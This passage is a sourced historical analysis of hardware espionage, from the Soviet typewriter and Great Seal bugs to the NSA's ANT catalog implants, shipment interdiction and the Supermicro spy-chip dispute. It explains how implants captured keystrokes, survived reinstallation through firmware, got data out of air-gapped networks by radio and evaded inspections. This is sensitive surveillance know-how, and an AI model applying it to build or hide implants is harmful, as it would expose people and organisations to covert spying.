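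Most of this recruitment is for sabotage, propaganda or photographing military sites. Officials have confirmed far fewer cases in which hired people used technical equipment to collect information. DutchNews described the teenagers' case as the first of its kind to come to light in the Netherlands.

In May 2025 a London judge sentenced six Bulgarians who had lived in Britain to between five and eleven years in prison for conspiring to spy for Russia. Prosecutors said the group had planned to use devices that capture the identifying numbers of mobile phones near an American base in Stuttgart, where they believed Ukrainian soldiers were training. Police arrested them in February 2023, before they could carry out the plan. They were adults with a large stock of surveillance equipment, so the people Russia hires are not always as inexperienced as a teenager.

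### What each substitute can do

The table compares the two substitutes with a traveling team like the one in The Hague. The entries for the recruit apply to a teenager with no access to the building.

| | Traveling officers | Hacked computer nearby | Recruited teenager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Travel, hotels and trained staff for each trip | Skilled hackers' time, with at least one extra break-in | Probably a small payment and a cheap device |
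| Risk to the sponsor | Arrest, expulsion and loss of equipment | Exposure of tools and methods | Low, if the recruiter stays anonymous |
| Skill needed | High, both on site and at home | High, but all of it remote | Low on site |
| Can do | Bring special equipment, choose a position and adapt to surprises | Join a Wi-Fi network within range, and return later | Map networks and take photographs |
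| Can't easily do | Stay for months without attracting attention | Reach a network that has no wireless connection | Install a sophisticated implant |

The hacked computer comes closest to replacing officers for breaking into Wi-Fi. It can stay within range for as long as its owner doesn't notice the hack, and the hackers need no cover story. But they have to find a badly protected neighbor, a computer in the right part of the building, and a target network they can get into. Officers can bring a better antenna or move their car. They can also look for signals other than Wi-Fi, which an ordinary computer's Wi-Fi adapter can't pick up.

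The teenager is useful to the sponsor mainly because he knows so little. Serebriakov's laptop linked one failed operation to several earlier ones, whereas a boy recruited on Telegram may be able to give the police only an account name and some instructions. He also costs little to replace. But the sponsor gives up control, since it can't easily tell whether he followed the route, talked to friends or was already being watched. In the Dutch case, police arrested the boys within about two months of the alleged walk.

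Recruits can do more if they already have a reason to be inside. A cleaner or a ship's crew member could plug in a device that somebody else had built. But hiding an implant inside a machine so that inspectors don't find it usually takes specialists who can work on the equipment undisturbed.

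## The bugged typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow, 1976 to 1984

In 1984 an NSA search called Project GUNMAN found implants in 16 IBM Selectric typewriters, 13 at the US embassy in Moscow and three at the consulate in Leningrad, now St. Petersburg. The implants let the KGB, the Soviet security service, read what American staff typed, starting as early as 1976 on one machine. Most of what the public knows about the project comes from *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), by an NSA historian who drew on internal reports and interviews with participants. Maneki is generous to the NSA and hard on the State Department, but frank about what investigators could not find out.

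Until then, American officials had believed that the Soviets spied on the embassy only with microphones, such as the one in a carved Great Seal that hung in the ambassador's residence until 1952.

### How the implant worked

Most typewriters of the time had a separate metal arm for each letter, but the Selectric printed from a ball embossed with characters. The ball tilted and turned to bring the right character to the paper. Crypto Museum's *IBM Selectric Bug*, a page on a website about historical spying equipment, describes the mechanism of the Selectric II, whose ball carried 88 characters in four rows of 22. A keystroke tilted the ball to one of the four rows and turned it by up to five steps in either direction, which gives 44 positions. The Shift key swung the ball half a turn to reach the other 44 characters.

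Six small metal parts controlled the tilt and turn, and each either moved or stayed still. This allowed 64 combinations, more than enough for the 44 positions. The typewriter therefore converted each letter into a six-digit binary code before printing it, and the implant only had to read that code.

The Soviets replaced these six parts with copies that had a strong magnet in the tip. They also replaced a metal support bar next to them with a hollow one that held the electronics. Sensors inside the bar registered the magnets' movements. The implant compressed each reading into a four-bit code, stored up to eight codes, and then sent them in a short radio burst to a nearby listening post. Someone typing 60 words a minute would trigger a burst about every two seconds. The KGB could switch the implant on and off by remote control.

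Four binary digits have only 16 combinations, too few for 26 letters, so some letters probably shared a code. Crypto Museum guesses that the most common letters each had their own code and the rarer ones shared codes. Someone reading the intercepts could then choose the most likely letter from the context. If B, K and V shared a code, for example, "em?assy" could only be "embassy." NSA analysts used the laws of probability to work out how the Soviets probably recovered the text.

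The implant also missed keys that didn't move the ball, including the space bar, backspace and hyphen. In Crypto Museum's example, a note that begins "Meeting with 'Jerry' at Tulip Hotel" comes out as "meetingwith'jerry'attuliphotel." Ordinary sentences remain readable in this form, but unusual names and figures would have been harder to recover because they are harder to guess from context.

### Reading text before encryption

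The embassy encrypted its secret messages with cipher machines, which it kept in a shielded room guarded by Marines. Anyone who intercepted a message on its way to Washington would get only scrambled text. But staff first wrote the messages in plain English, often on typewriters. An implant in the keyboard collected the words before they were encrypted, so the strength of the cipher didn't matter. The implant could also collect drafts and internal memos that nobody sent.

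A bugged typewriter revealed only what people typed on it, so the KGB could not use it to read incoming messages unless someone retyped them.

Many NSA specialists had expected to find any implant in a cipher machine, one technician told Maneki, and the discovery taught them to pay more attention to equipment that handles readable text. The Soviets already barred their own staff from using electric typewriters for classified work. They sent manual ones to their embassies in diplomatic pouches and kept them in sealed containers when not in use.

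### The warning and the president's approval

In August 1983 the NSA learned that a friendly government had found a Soviet implant in equipment at its own embassy. Maneki does not name the country. Crypto Museum, citing a 2015 article by Alexander Korolkov, identifies it as France. It says the French had found the device in January 1983 in a teleprinter (a machine that sends and prints telegraph messages) at their Moscow embassy.

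The NSA's director, Lieutenant General Lincoln Faurer, sent analysts to examine the device. It was very different from the ones later found in the typewriters, but like them it was wireless and remotely controlled. Most technicians would not have found it by taking the equipment apart. Its components required a large, modern industry, so the analysts assumed that the Soviets had made more. They also reasoned that if the KGB went to such trouble to spy on a US ally, it would do at least as much against the United States.

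Walter Deeley, who ran communications security at the NSA, and a colleague in research drew up a plan to replace the embassy's electronic equipment and bring the old machines home, where engineers could examine them more thoroughly and without Soviet interference. Examining them in Moscow would also have put technicians at risk, since the Soviets had a history of poisoning or otherwise injuring foreign technicians who investigated bugs in their embassies.

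Faurer did not want to take the plan to the State Department, which ran the embassy, because the NSA had been criticizing the department's security for years and relations were poor. He also thought the CIA would mishandle it. The NSA instead went to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and then to the White House. President Reagan approved the project in February 1984. At first, the White House let the NSA brief only the secretary of state and the director of the CIA. After some pleading, it allowed one more State Department official.

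### Eleven tons of equipment

Deeley gave his staff 100 days to replace almost everything at the embassy that plugged into a wall, including computers, copiers, teleprinters and cipher machines. The embassy had no central inventory, and a visible stocktaking might have alerted the Soviets, so NSA communications staff discreetly collected information about the equipment. They often found that the diagrams did not match it.

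About 60 percent of the replacements came from the NSA's own stock and other sources, and the agency bought the rest. Typewriters were the exception, because the embassy needed 250 Selectrics that could run on Soviet power and the NSA could get only 50. It used them to replace the typewriters in the most sensitive areas.

Before shipping the new equipment, the staff X-rayed each item, took it apart and recorded anything unusual so they could check later whether anyone had altered it. They sealed the equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets could not reproduce, and fastened the crates' burlap wrapping with staples that had microscopic markings. In May 1984 the shipment, about 10 tons, went by military aircraft to Frankfurt and on to Moscow in stages. It attracted little attention because the embassy usually received large deliveries in spring, after its outdoor hoist had thawed.

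The ambassador, Arthur Hartman, learned of the project from a handwritten note and told his staff that they were getting a communications upgrade. After the first day, the Soviets cut the power to the elevator for what they called preventive maintenance, so the team carried most of the equipment by hand, up and down stairways that the teleprinters barely fit through. The team packed each old machine in the box that its replacement had come in. About 11 tons of equipment went back to the NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland.

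### The X-ray search

About 25 people took part in the search, many of them working in trailers. They looked over each item, X-rayed it and compared the images with known standards for that model. Without a known-good unit for comparison, it is hard to tell from an X-ray of a complicated machine which parts do not belong. Deeley offered $5,000 to the person who found a bug.

The searchers finished with the cipher machines before they turned to the typewriters. On the evening of July 23, 1984, a technician working alone, whom Crypto Museum names as Michael Arneson, noticed an extra coil on the power switch of a Selectric. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw circuits in the keyboard that he recognized as a bug.

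His colleagues were less sure the next morning, because some typewriters had electronic memory, which could have explained the additional circuits. The location persuaded them, since there was no obvious reason for so many circuits to be inside a metal bar. Even with a good reference, the comparison revealed only an anomaly, and engineers who knew the machine had to decide what it meant.

Six of the 44 typewriters in the shipment contained implants. The NSA then trained people from other agencies to inspect machines in the field, and the searches turned up seven more bugged typewriters in Moscow and three in Leningrad.

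### What the search cost

Checking the equipment of one embassy took months of preparation, about 10 tons of replacements, and a team working six days a week for weeks before it found anything. Maneki gives no total cost. Film was also scarce. One analyst recalled that the team had used 10,000 sheets of Polaroid film, when the company made only about 3,000 a year. The analyst had therefore discouraged the wide use of X-rays. In NSA's *Learning from the Enemy*, the partly declassified original of the history, the analyst was thankful that a colleague had ignored this advice and X-rayed the entire typewriter.

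The technician who found the implant said he had been lucky and could easily have missed it after looking at so many X-rays. The search also depended on taking every machine out of service and shipping it to a laboratory, which the operator of a data center with thousands of servers could hardly do.

### Why earlier inspections missed the implants

The United States regularly sent teams to search the embassy for bugs, work known as technical surveillance countermeasures (TSCM). Much of their equipment dated from the 1950s. The implants' radio bursts were too short for the older receivers to register, and they were close in frequency to Soviet television broadcasts, which masked them. The KGB could also turn the implants off when inspectors were nearby. The inspectors had a detector for hidden electronics, but the Soviets apparently knew about it and had designed the implant to escape it.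 Newer equipment might have picked up the signals, but only if the typewriter and the implant were both on while the inspectors were listening in the right frequency range.

In 1978, inspectors also found an antenna in an embassy chimney but never worked out what it was for. According to Crypto Museum, it suited two of the three frequency bands the implants used, and it probably relayed the weak signals of the early versions to the listening post.

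That same year, a technician examined the embassy's typewriters. He assumed that any bug would draw on the typewriter's power supply, so he X-rayed only the motor and the parts around the power switch. Maneki explains that he found nothing because the implants of the time ran on batteries. Her explanation does not quite fit her own dates, since the first implant that used the typewriter's power went to Moscow in November 1977. He may not have examined the typewriter that contained it, or its switch may have looked normal, since the Soviets altered the switch only in some versions.

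### How the implants got into the typewriters

Nobody has established where the Soviets altered the typewriters. Crypto Museum suggests Moscow or Poland. Maneki, citing an FBI report, considers it most likely that Soviet intelligence altered them before delivery, while Soviet customs officials had them. Investigators found no indication that an American had helped. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install an implant in half an hour, and Crypto Museum estimates that the whole job, including unpacking and repacking, took less than an hour.

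The typewriters were easy to intercept. Equipment for handling classified information was supposed to travel with special couriers, but according to Crypto Museum, the typewriters came by ordinary freight with office furniture, without tamper-evident packaging. Intercepting equipment in transit to tamper with it is called interdiction, and the NSA later did it too.

How the KGB chose which typewriters to bug is less clear. John Bainbridge, a State Department engineer who took part in the 1978 inspection, said in an oral history published by The Foreign Service Journal (2024) that the Soviets could not control where the typewriters went in the building, so they bugged as many as they could. Crypto Museum suggests they could have been more selective, because some typewriters had been modified under a US program called TEMPEST to limit their emanations. The modifications would have marked these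 machines as intended for sensitive work.

The numbers are slight evidence of selection. About one in seven of the typewriters that the NSA brought home, which came from the most sensitive areas, contained an implant. If the embassy had about 250 Selectrics in all, the rate among the others was closer to one in 30. But the counts are small, and field inspections may have missed some implants.

It is also unclear whether anyone serviced the implants after delivery. On some of the later battery-powered ones, a person could check the batteries by removing a screw. The Soviets may have done this only before delivery. If they also did it afterward, they needed someone who could get to the typewriter.

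### What the Soviets could have read

The National Cryptologic Foundation's *1984* (2024), a short anniversary notice, says the Soviets could steal American secrets from the two buildings for eight years. That figure is accurate for the operation as a whole but not for most of the typewriters. The table combines delivery dates from the NSA history with Crypto Museum's breakdown by city.

| Delivered | Moscow | Leningrad | Running total |
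|---|---|---|---|
| October 1976 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| April 1977 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| November 1977 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| February 1982 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| March 1982 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| January 1984 | 4 | 0 | 16 |

Ten of the 16 machines arrived in 1982 or later, and four had been in Moscow for only about six months when the NSA found the first implant. On average the typewriters had been in place for less than four years. The embassy could have discarded other bugged typewriters before anyone knew to look for them, so the table may be incomplete.

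The implants may not have been on the whole time either. Bainbridge feared that the KGB had turned them back on at some point after the Americans found the antenna in 1978, which would mean that it had earlier shut them off.

The importance of what the Soviets read depended on who used each typewriter. The FBI tried to find out where the 16 machines had stood and to whom the embassy and consulate had assigned them, but it failed because the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years and its staff changed posts about as often. The FBI also could not determine from these records when the typewriters had arrived. The dates in the table come from NSA reports of October 1984, and Maneki does not explain how the agency obtained them.

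When CBS News broke the story in March 1985, it reported that the Soviets had received everything from routine memos to highly classified documents, depending on the typewriter. That describes what the bugs could have captured. Maneki calls the operation a "lucrative source of information" but says the damage was difficult to quantify, and she cites no document that the Soviets are known to have read. The notes of the partly declassified history cite a July 1985 damage assessment by a State Department team, but the censors seem to have removed the passage that drew on it.

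The best evidence that the operation was valuable is that the Soviets built at least five versions of the implant and were still delivering new ones in January 1984, more than seven years after the first. They probably would not have done that for a source that produced only supply orders.

### What the United States changed

The State Department created a Bureau of Diplomatic Security in November 1985. Maneki attributes this to the publicity about the typewriters. Robert Lamb, who later headed the bureau, gave more weight to the bombings of the embassies in Beirut and Kuwait in his oral history in The Foreign Service Journal. The typewriters were probably one reason among several. In 1986 Congress added $35 million for embassy security, but the agencies made only some of the recommended improvements because they cooperated poorly.

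Progress in Moscow was slow. In 1987, after a spying scandal involving the embassy's Marine guards, officials confiscated the embassy's electric typewriters, presuming they were compromised, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2007). A presidential panel that year harshly criticized the State Department, the ambassador and the Marines for neglecting security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Scores Envoy to Moscow, Marines*. The United States also rejected a new embassy building in Moscow, begun in 1979, because it was full of bugs, which better control of shipments would not have prevented.

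In 1988, the State Department built a facility to inspect and package all equipment for handling readable text before it went overseas. This was the change that most directly addressed the typewriter operation, and the facility was still operating in 2012, when the NSA published the first unclassified edition of Maneki's history. According to Bainbridge, the department also began to inspect its Washington headquarters routinely after finding that the Russians had got into that building too.

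The NSA expanded its work on tamper-evident packaging and developed labels with holograms and prisms that an intruder could not easily replace after removing them. In 1989 it brought this work together in a new division that included a branch to train the products' users. In the spring of 1984, an NSA chemist had visited the USS *Mount Whitney*, where the man in charge of the ship's cipher keys praised the plastic bags that the tamper-proof canisters came in, which he was using to store fish bait. He had taken all the keys out of their canister at once instead of only the one he needed that day.

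## Hardware implants and intercepted shipments in the leaked NSA documents

By 2010 the NSA was altering computer equipment on its way to foreign buyers, much as the KGB had altered typewriters on their way to the American embassy. Most of what the public knows about this comes from two leaked documents, a catalog of spying tools and a short article from an internal newsletter.

### The ANT catalog

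In December 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel published 49 pages of a classified NSA catalog, dated between June 2008 and April 2009. *Catalog Advertises NSA Toolbox* (Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker, 2013) presented it as evidence that the agency had back doors into many common devices. An NSA division called ANT wrote the catalog for Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the unit that hacks the agency's hardest targets. The products in it include fake cell towers, software for phones and firewalls, and devices read by a radio beam, such as RAGEMASTER.

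Der Spiegel did not say who had supplied the catalog. Laura Poitras, a filmmaker who was one of Edward Snowden's main contacts, co-wrote the magazine's report, according to R&D World's *NSA Intercepts Computer Deliveries* (2014), a reprint of an Associated Press story. The New York Times later counted the catalog among the Snowden documents, but many people who have followed the leaks think it came from someone other than Snowden.

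A later leak makes the catalog easier to believe. In August 2016, a group calling itself Shadow Brokers released hacking tools that almost certainly belonged to the NSA, according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Healey, 2016). Some of the tools exploited unknown flaws in security products from Cisco and Juniper, whose firewalls also appear in the catalog.

A catalog page typically gives a product's function, price and status. The NSA describes one implant for Cisco firewalls as "widely deployed," and one for phone SIM cards as released but never deployed. Other products were still prototypes. No page names a person or organization the agency targeted, or describes what an operation collected. A page marked "deployed" is therefore good evidence that the NSA used the product somewhere, but it doesn't show where, or how well the product worked.

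### A radio in a USB plug

COTTONMOUTH-I looked like an ordinary USB plug but contained a tiny computer and a radio. Once somebody plugged it into a computer, an operator outside could send commands, load malware and receive data by radio. This worked even on an air-gapped network, because the plug provided its own radio link. One version came permanently attached to a USB keyboard.

COTTONMOUTH-I cost $1,015,000 for 50 units, or about $20,300 each. Much of that probably went toward making the parts small enough. The computer inside, which the catalog also lists separately, cost $6,250 each in batches of 100. The spying cable that Nevo described in 2024 also hides a wireless device in a USB connector, and it costs less than one percent as much as COTTONMOUTH-I. The two products have different capabilities, but the price difference suggests that this kind of miniaturization no longer requires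 a state's budget.

The table lists the catalog's main implants for USB and network connections. Schneier on Security's *COTTONMOUTH-II* (2014) and *COTTONMOUTH-III*, both clean transcriptions, also give the prices of those models.

| Product | Hiding place | Function | Price for 50 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COTTONMOUTH-I | USB plug | Radio link to a computer and its network | $1,015,000 | Due January 2009 |
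| COTTONMOUTH-II | Double USB socket | Link between a computer and a transmitter hidden elsewhere in its case | $200,000 | Due September 2008, with further work needed |
| COTTONMOUTH-III | Combined network and USB socket | Radio link to a computer and its network | $1,248,000 | Due May 2009 |
| FIREWALK | Combined network and USB socket | Copies network traffic and inserts the operator's own | $537,000 | Prototype due August 2008 |

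All four pages date from August 2008, so most of these products weren't ready when ANT advertised them. Some may have arrived late or never reached a target.

Most of the software in the catalog has a unit cost of zero because the NSA could copy it for free. Each implant in the table cost thousands of dollars, and someone had to get it into the right machine. This would have limited the implants to targets that the NSA could not reach more cheaply.

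### Implants that put malware back

A computer's firmware is the software that starts the machine before its operating system loads. On the servers in the catalog, it is called the BIOS and is stored in a chip on the main board. Erasing the hard drive and installing a new operating system doesn't change this chip, so an implant in the firmware can reinstall the spying software afterward. ANT's developers called this "persistence," according to a passage from Der Spiegel that Boing Boing (2013) reproduced.

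DEITYBOUNCE did this on four models of Dell PowerEdge server. It ran while Windows was loading and could put the malware back each time the machine powered on. It needed no extra hardware. The NSA could install it over a network. If the agency had intercepted the server in shipment, someone without technical training could install it from a thumb drive.

IRONCHEF combined altered firmware with a hardware implant on the board of a Hewlett-Packard ProLiant server. The implant had a two-way radio and exchanged data with the firmware over a simple chip-to-chip connection. The NSA would intercept the server and install the implant along with separate spying software. If the owner later removed the software, operators at a listening post could get back into the server by radio, find out why the software had disappeared and reinstall it.

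This gave the NSA a way back into the server that did not depend on its network connection. Deleting the malware and disconnecting the server from the internet would not have kept the agency out, and neither would replacing the hard drive.

Other products hid in the firmware of hard drives, firewalls and routers. On some Juniper routers, the spying software was supposed to survive even the replacement of the memory card that held the operating system.

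### Getting data out by radio

Several of the implants used HOWLERMONKEY, a small radio that ANT made in different shapes to fit the available space. It had a short to medium range, so the data often needed a relay. Implants could pass data to one another, or to a stronger transmitter in the same machine.

FIREWALK sat in a network socket in an office, read the traffic passing through and sent selected parts out by radio. The operator could also send traffic into the network, as if from a computer inside the building. A firewall between the network and the internet would not stop this, because the data did not pass through it.

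These radios only partly solved the problem of getting data out, because someone still had to place a receiver or relay within range. An implant in internet-connected equipment could instead send its data over the network, but the owner might notice the traffic.

The SOMBERKNAVE software instead looked for an unused Wi-Fi adapter in an isolated Windows XP computer and used it to try to join a nearby network with internet access. It did not transmit if the owner was using the adapter. Like the Russian hackers in Washington in 2022, the NSA could get a radio link by using equipment already in place.

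### Interdiction

*Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets*, a 2010 NSA newsletter article, describes how the agency altered shipments. The head of a TAO branch called Access and Target Development wrote it. SIGINT, or signals intelligence, is intelligence from intercepted communications and other signals.

The agency diverted shipments of routers, servers and similar devices to a secret location. There, TAO employees opened the packages and installed "beacon" implants, which later contacted the NSA. They repacked the devices and sent them on to the buyer. According to R&D World, Der Spiegel reported that TAO could call on the FBI and the CIA for help if it learned that a target had ordered a new computer.

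The article reports one case in which the NSA altered equipment bound for the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, which was going to use it in the country's main internet network. Several months later, a beacon connected to the agency. The operators used the connection to explore the network and discovered that it also carried Syria's mobile phone system.

They had never got into that phone system before. They began automatically collecting its billing records, which showed who had called whom and where the callers were. From there they reached the records of other mobile networks in the region and a telephone switch that gave them the content of calls. A copy of the article released in May 2014 ends before this part, but a fuller version includes it.

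In the Syrian case, one altered shipment gave the agency access to many people's communications, which shows why the author counted interdiction among TAO's most productive operations. But the author managed the unit and was describing its success to colleagues who might want its services. The author doesn't say how many shipments the unit altered or how many implants never made contact.

It also doesn't say whether the Syrian beacon was an added circuit or altered software. One photo caption mentions a "load station" that implants a beacon, which sounds more like loading software. If so, the X-ray comparison that exposed the typewriter bugs would not have detected it, because every part would have been original. A buyer who inspects deliveries therefore has to check both the hardware and the firmware.

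### What the manufacturers said

The companies named in the catalog denied helping the NSA. In a statement quoted in The Register's *How the NSA hacks PCs, phones, routers, hard disks*, Cisco said it did not work with any government to weaken its products or install back doors. It said it knew of no new vulnerabilities and would fix any it found. Juniper said it was investigating the alleged compromises. Microsoft, responding to a claim that the NSA read Windows crash reports, said it gave no government "direct or unfettered access" to customer data.

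These denials are compatible with the leaked documents, because in interdiction the agency alters a product after it leaves the factory, and the manufacturer doesn't have to take part or even know. Der Spiegel saw no sign that the companies were complicit, according to Vermont Public's *Report Details NSA's Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data*. Even an honest manufacturer therefore gives a buyer little assurance that a particular delivery hasn't been altered.

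### How many computers

*NSA radio software can pry open computers* (The New York Times, January 2014) reported that the NSA had put software implants in nearly 100,000 computers around the world, mostly over networks. The report also described radio implants, which the agency had used since at least 2008 to reach computers not connected to the internet. These were small circuit boards and USB devices, some of which sent data to a briefcase-sized relay station that could be miles away. In most cases, a spy, a manufacturer or an unwitting user had to insert the hardware.

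The figure of 100,000 covers the software, and the newspaper gave no number for the hardware. PBS NewsHour's *NSA has open door into 100,000 computers, thanks to radio waves* (2014) implies in its headline that the NSA reached all of them by radio, but the article explains that the NSA installed most of the software over networks.

The targets the newspaper named included units of the Chinese army, Russian military networks, Mexican police and drug cartels, and trade institutions in the European Union. But the report lists them as targets of the software program and doesn't specify which of them, if any, also had radio hardware. At catalog prices, 100,000 COTTONMOUTH-I plugs would have cost about $2 billion, so the number of hardware implants was probably far smaller.

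### The dispute over Supermicro

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported a much larger hardware operation by China. It said Chinese military agents had hidden chips the size of a grain of rice on server boards from Supermicro, an American company whose boards were made in China. The chips supposedly let spies alter a server's operating system and control the server remotely.

According to Meyer (2018), Bloomberg reported that China's military had hidden spy chips in hardware used by US warships. Security testers reportedly found the first chips while examining Elemental, a video company that Amazon was about to buy. Apple reportedly found some as well, and altered servers were said to have reached the US Defense Department. Bloomberg cited 17 sources, including six current and former national security officials, two people at Amazon's cloud division and three Apple insiders. It put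 the number of affected companies at almost 30, but nobody had corroborated the story a day after publication (Krebs on Security, 2018).

Amazon, Apple and Supermicro denied the story in detail. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called it "100 percent a lie." Supermicro (2021) later collected US officials' responses. The homeland security secretary said her department had no evidence to support the article, the director of national intelligence had seen no evidence of tampering, and the NSA was "befuddled." One of the story's named sources also disavowed it. An investigations firm found no evidence for the claims, according to Data Center Dynamics, but it wasn't fully independent because Supermicro had hired it.

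Bloomberg never retracted the article, and in February 2021 it published a longer one. According to Data Center Dynamics, Bloomberg reported that the Defense Department had found thousands of its servers sending data to China in 2010, that Intel had a similar incident in 2014, and that the FBI had been investigating since 2012. US officials had supposedly left many of the servers in use so that China would not learn of the discovery. A security executive said the Air Force had briefed him about a chip that "was architected onto the final device." Supermicro again denied the claims, and the NSA said it could not confirm that the incident Bloomberg asked about had ever occurred.

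Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, criticized the new article for relying heavily on anonymous and secondhand sources and noted that it did not develop the original claims about Apple and Amazon. He also asked why no spy chip had appeared in public in more than two years, and none is publicly known to have surfaced since.

The missing chip is the most serious problem for Bloomberg's account. If implants had reached almost 30 companies, many engineers would have had access to an altered board, and any of them could have photographed it or given it to a laboratory. A government may have reasons to keep such a discovery secret, but doing so is hard. CBS News reported on the typewriter bugs about eight months after the NSA found the first one, even though far fewer people had handled the evidence.

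The denials were also stronger than necessary. An agency protecting an investigation can decline to comment, and so could Apple and Amazon. Apple instead wrote to Congress to deny the story, which would have been very risky if its own staff had found the chips.

A hidden chip is still technically possible. IRONCHEF combined added hardware with altered firmware in a server in 2008. But an attacker might not need a chip. According to the timeline in emptywheel's *Rattled*, researchers published security flaws in Supermicro's own firmware in June 2018, and Amazon advised its customers to upgrade. The dispute may have arisen because some of Bloomberg's sources had heard about real problems with firmware or software updates, which turned into a story about chips as people retold it. Supermicro acknowledges that an Intel employee once raised a concern, which it says it could not verify but took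 steps to address.

Adding chips at the factory would also be an odd way to target particular companies, since each board sold to another buyer would be another chance for someone to find the implant. It makes more sense for a state that has easy access to the factories and wants many targets, as Bloomberg supposed.

### What still applies to current servers

Der Spiegel warned in 2013 that the catalog was already out of date and probably incomplete. Some of the servers and phones it covered were no longer on sale by then. DEITYBOUNCE ran on Windows 2000, 2003 and XP, so it is unlikely to turn up in a new data center. Many newer servers also check that their firmware carries the manufacturer's digital signature before running it, which makes the firmware harder to replace.

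The general methods are still more relevant than the specific products. Servers still start from firmware that the operating system can't fully inspect, and their sockets and cables still have room for a small circuit, which the server can power. Servers also still pass through warehouses and freight companies on the way from the factory to the buyer. Signed firmware doesn't protect against a device like FIREWALK, which reads data from the network socket without changing the server's own software.

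An implant can also hide in the management controller, a small, separate computer on a server's main board with its own processor, memory and firmware. Administrators use it to restart the server, check its temperature or install an operating system remotely. It keeps running when the main computer is off, as long as the server has power.

An implant there would have many of the advantages that ANT built into its products. It would survive a new operating system and a new hard drive, and security software on the main computer would have difficulty detecting it. The controller can already restart the server and change what it runs, so an attacker who took it over would need to add less. A data center with thousands of servers can't easily do without these controllers, because its staff would have to go to each machine in person.

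The attacker would still have to get the data out. Careful operators put management controllers on a separate network with no direct route to the internet, which would cut off an implant that relied on the controller's own connection. The attacker would then need either a way into that network or a radio like those ANT sold, with a receiver nearby.

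## Devices read by a radio beam, from the Great Seal bug to the ANT catalog

An implant with its own radio needs power, and a search team may detect its signal whenever it transmits. By 1952 Soviet engineers had avoided both problems by keeping the transmitter outside the building and hiding in the room only an object that reflected a radio beam differently when somebody spoke. American officials found one in Moscow that year, inside a carved wooden copy of the Great Seal of the United States. The ANT catalog listed retroreflectors that use the same principle to read computer screens and keyboards as well.

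### A microphone without a battery

A Soviet youth organization gave the carving to the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, in 1945, probably on August 4, as a gesture of friendship between wartime allies. *The Great Seal Bug* (Reuvers and Simons, 2015), a Crypto Museum page that draws on a declassified FBI report, describes the device the Americans later found behind the eagle's beak as a copper cylinder about an inch across, with a nine-inch antenna and no wires or battery. A membrane about a tenth as thick as a human hair closed one end of the cylinder.

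The cylinder was a resonant cavity, a metal chamber in which radio waves of one frequency build up, much as one note builds up in a bottle when someone blows across the top. That frequency depended partly on the gap between the membrane and a metal disc just behind it. Speech vibrated the membrane, which changed the gap and shifted the frequency slightly. Soviet operators in a nearby building or van aimed a steady radio beam of about 1,700 megahertz at the house. As the cavity moved in and out of tune with the beam, the strength of the reflection from its antenna changed, and the operators' receiver turned those changes back into speech.

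The FBI tested the device at 75 feet and rated the speech quality as good. It had no battery to run down, so it could have worked for decades. Receiving the signal outside was the difficult part, because the receiver had to pick out a faint, changing reflection while a strong transmitter was running nearby on the same frequency.

### How the Americans found it

With the beam off, the device gave off no signal. State Department security staff ran a metal detector over the carving in 1951 and found nothing, according to *"The Thing" and I*, an article by NSA's historians. Either the detector missed the device or the carving was empty. The hollow inside was larger than necessary, so investigators later suspected that it had once held a bigger model and that the Soviets had removed it before the 1951 inspections.

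The first clue came by accident in 1951, when a British officer monitoring Soviet military aircraft heard the British air attaché's voice on his radio. An American officer then picked up a conversation from the US ambassador's office. He sent an assistant to walk around the room announcing which corner he was in, and the signal quickly disappeared. Searchers took the room apart and found nothing. The announcements had probably warned the Soviets to turn off the beam.

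In September 1952 Joseph Bezjian, a State Department technician, moved into Ambassador George Kennan's residence posing as a house guest, and a colleague smuggled in his equipment. Kennan then dictated a fake classified memo, which gave the Soviets a reason to listen. From the attic, Bezjian picked up Kennan's voice on a receiver that responds to any strong radio signal nearby, whatever its frequency. He followed the signal to the library and traced it to the seal within about four minutes. Kennan kept dictating until the signal cut out.

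Nobody knows how long the Soviets had been listening. Reuvers and Simons say seven years, and NSA's *Cold War* (2021), a museum page, says six. But NSA's historians think the carving was in storage until 1949, and they cite a State Department estimate that the Soviets put the device in the residence that year. If the later date is right, the seal did not pick up the conversations of Secretary of State George Marshall, who used the library as an office during a 1947 conference. CIA's *Compromise of the Great Seal* concludes that it is difficult to determine what the Soviets learned.

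The device had the serial number 11, which suggests the Soviets made others. The NSA article says no more of this type ever turned up. A 1953 newspaper report cited by Reuvers and Simons claimed that the British had found a similar one in their own ambassador's office.

### Western copies

Peter Wright, a British engineer working for MI5, took ten weeks to figure out how the Great Seal bug worked, then developed a British version that used modified umbrellas as antennas. The CIA paid a Dutch radar laboratory to develop similar devices for it under the code name EASYCHAIR, and in 1958 used the technology to listen to the Soviet embassy in The Hague for more than six months.

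By 1965 the CIA had lost interest in passive bugs, mainly because they needed strong beams. It turned to bugs with low-power transmitters. The ANT catalog shows that the NSA was developing beam-read devices again by 2008, although its reflectors were not all fully passive.

### RAGEMASTER, SURLYSPAWN and LOUDAUTO

The security expert Bruce Schneier posted the catalog's pages on his blog in 2014, one at a time. Three of the retroreflectors cost $30 each, far less than the catalog's USB and network implants. They could be this cheap because equipment outside the room sent the radio beam and processed its reflection. Each retroreflector mainly had to vary the strength of the reflection from a small antenna in step with a signal in the room.

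RAGEMASTER hid in the cable between a computer and its monitor, usually in the thick bead near the plug. It worked on VGA cables, which carry red, green and blue as separate analog signals. According to *RAGEMASTER* (Schneier, 2014), the device tapped the red line, which the NSA had found gave the clearest picture. The red signal varied how the device reflected the radio beam, and the operator recovered an image of the screen from the reflection. The image was presumably in a single color, but text would still be readable because black on white shows up clearly in red alone. The catalog lists RAGEMASTER as operational.

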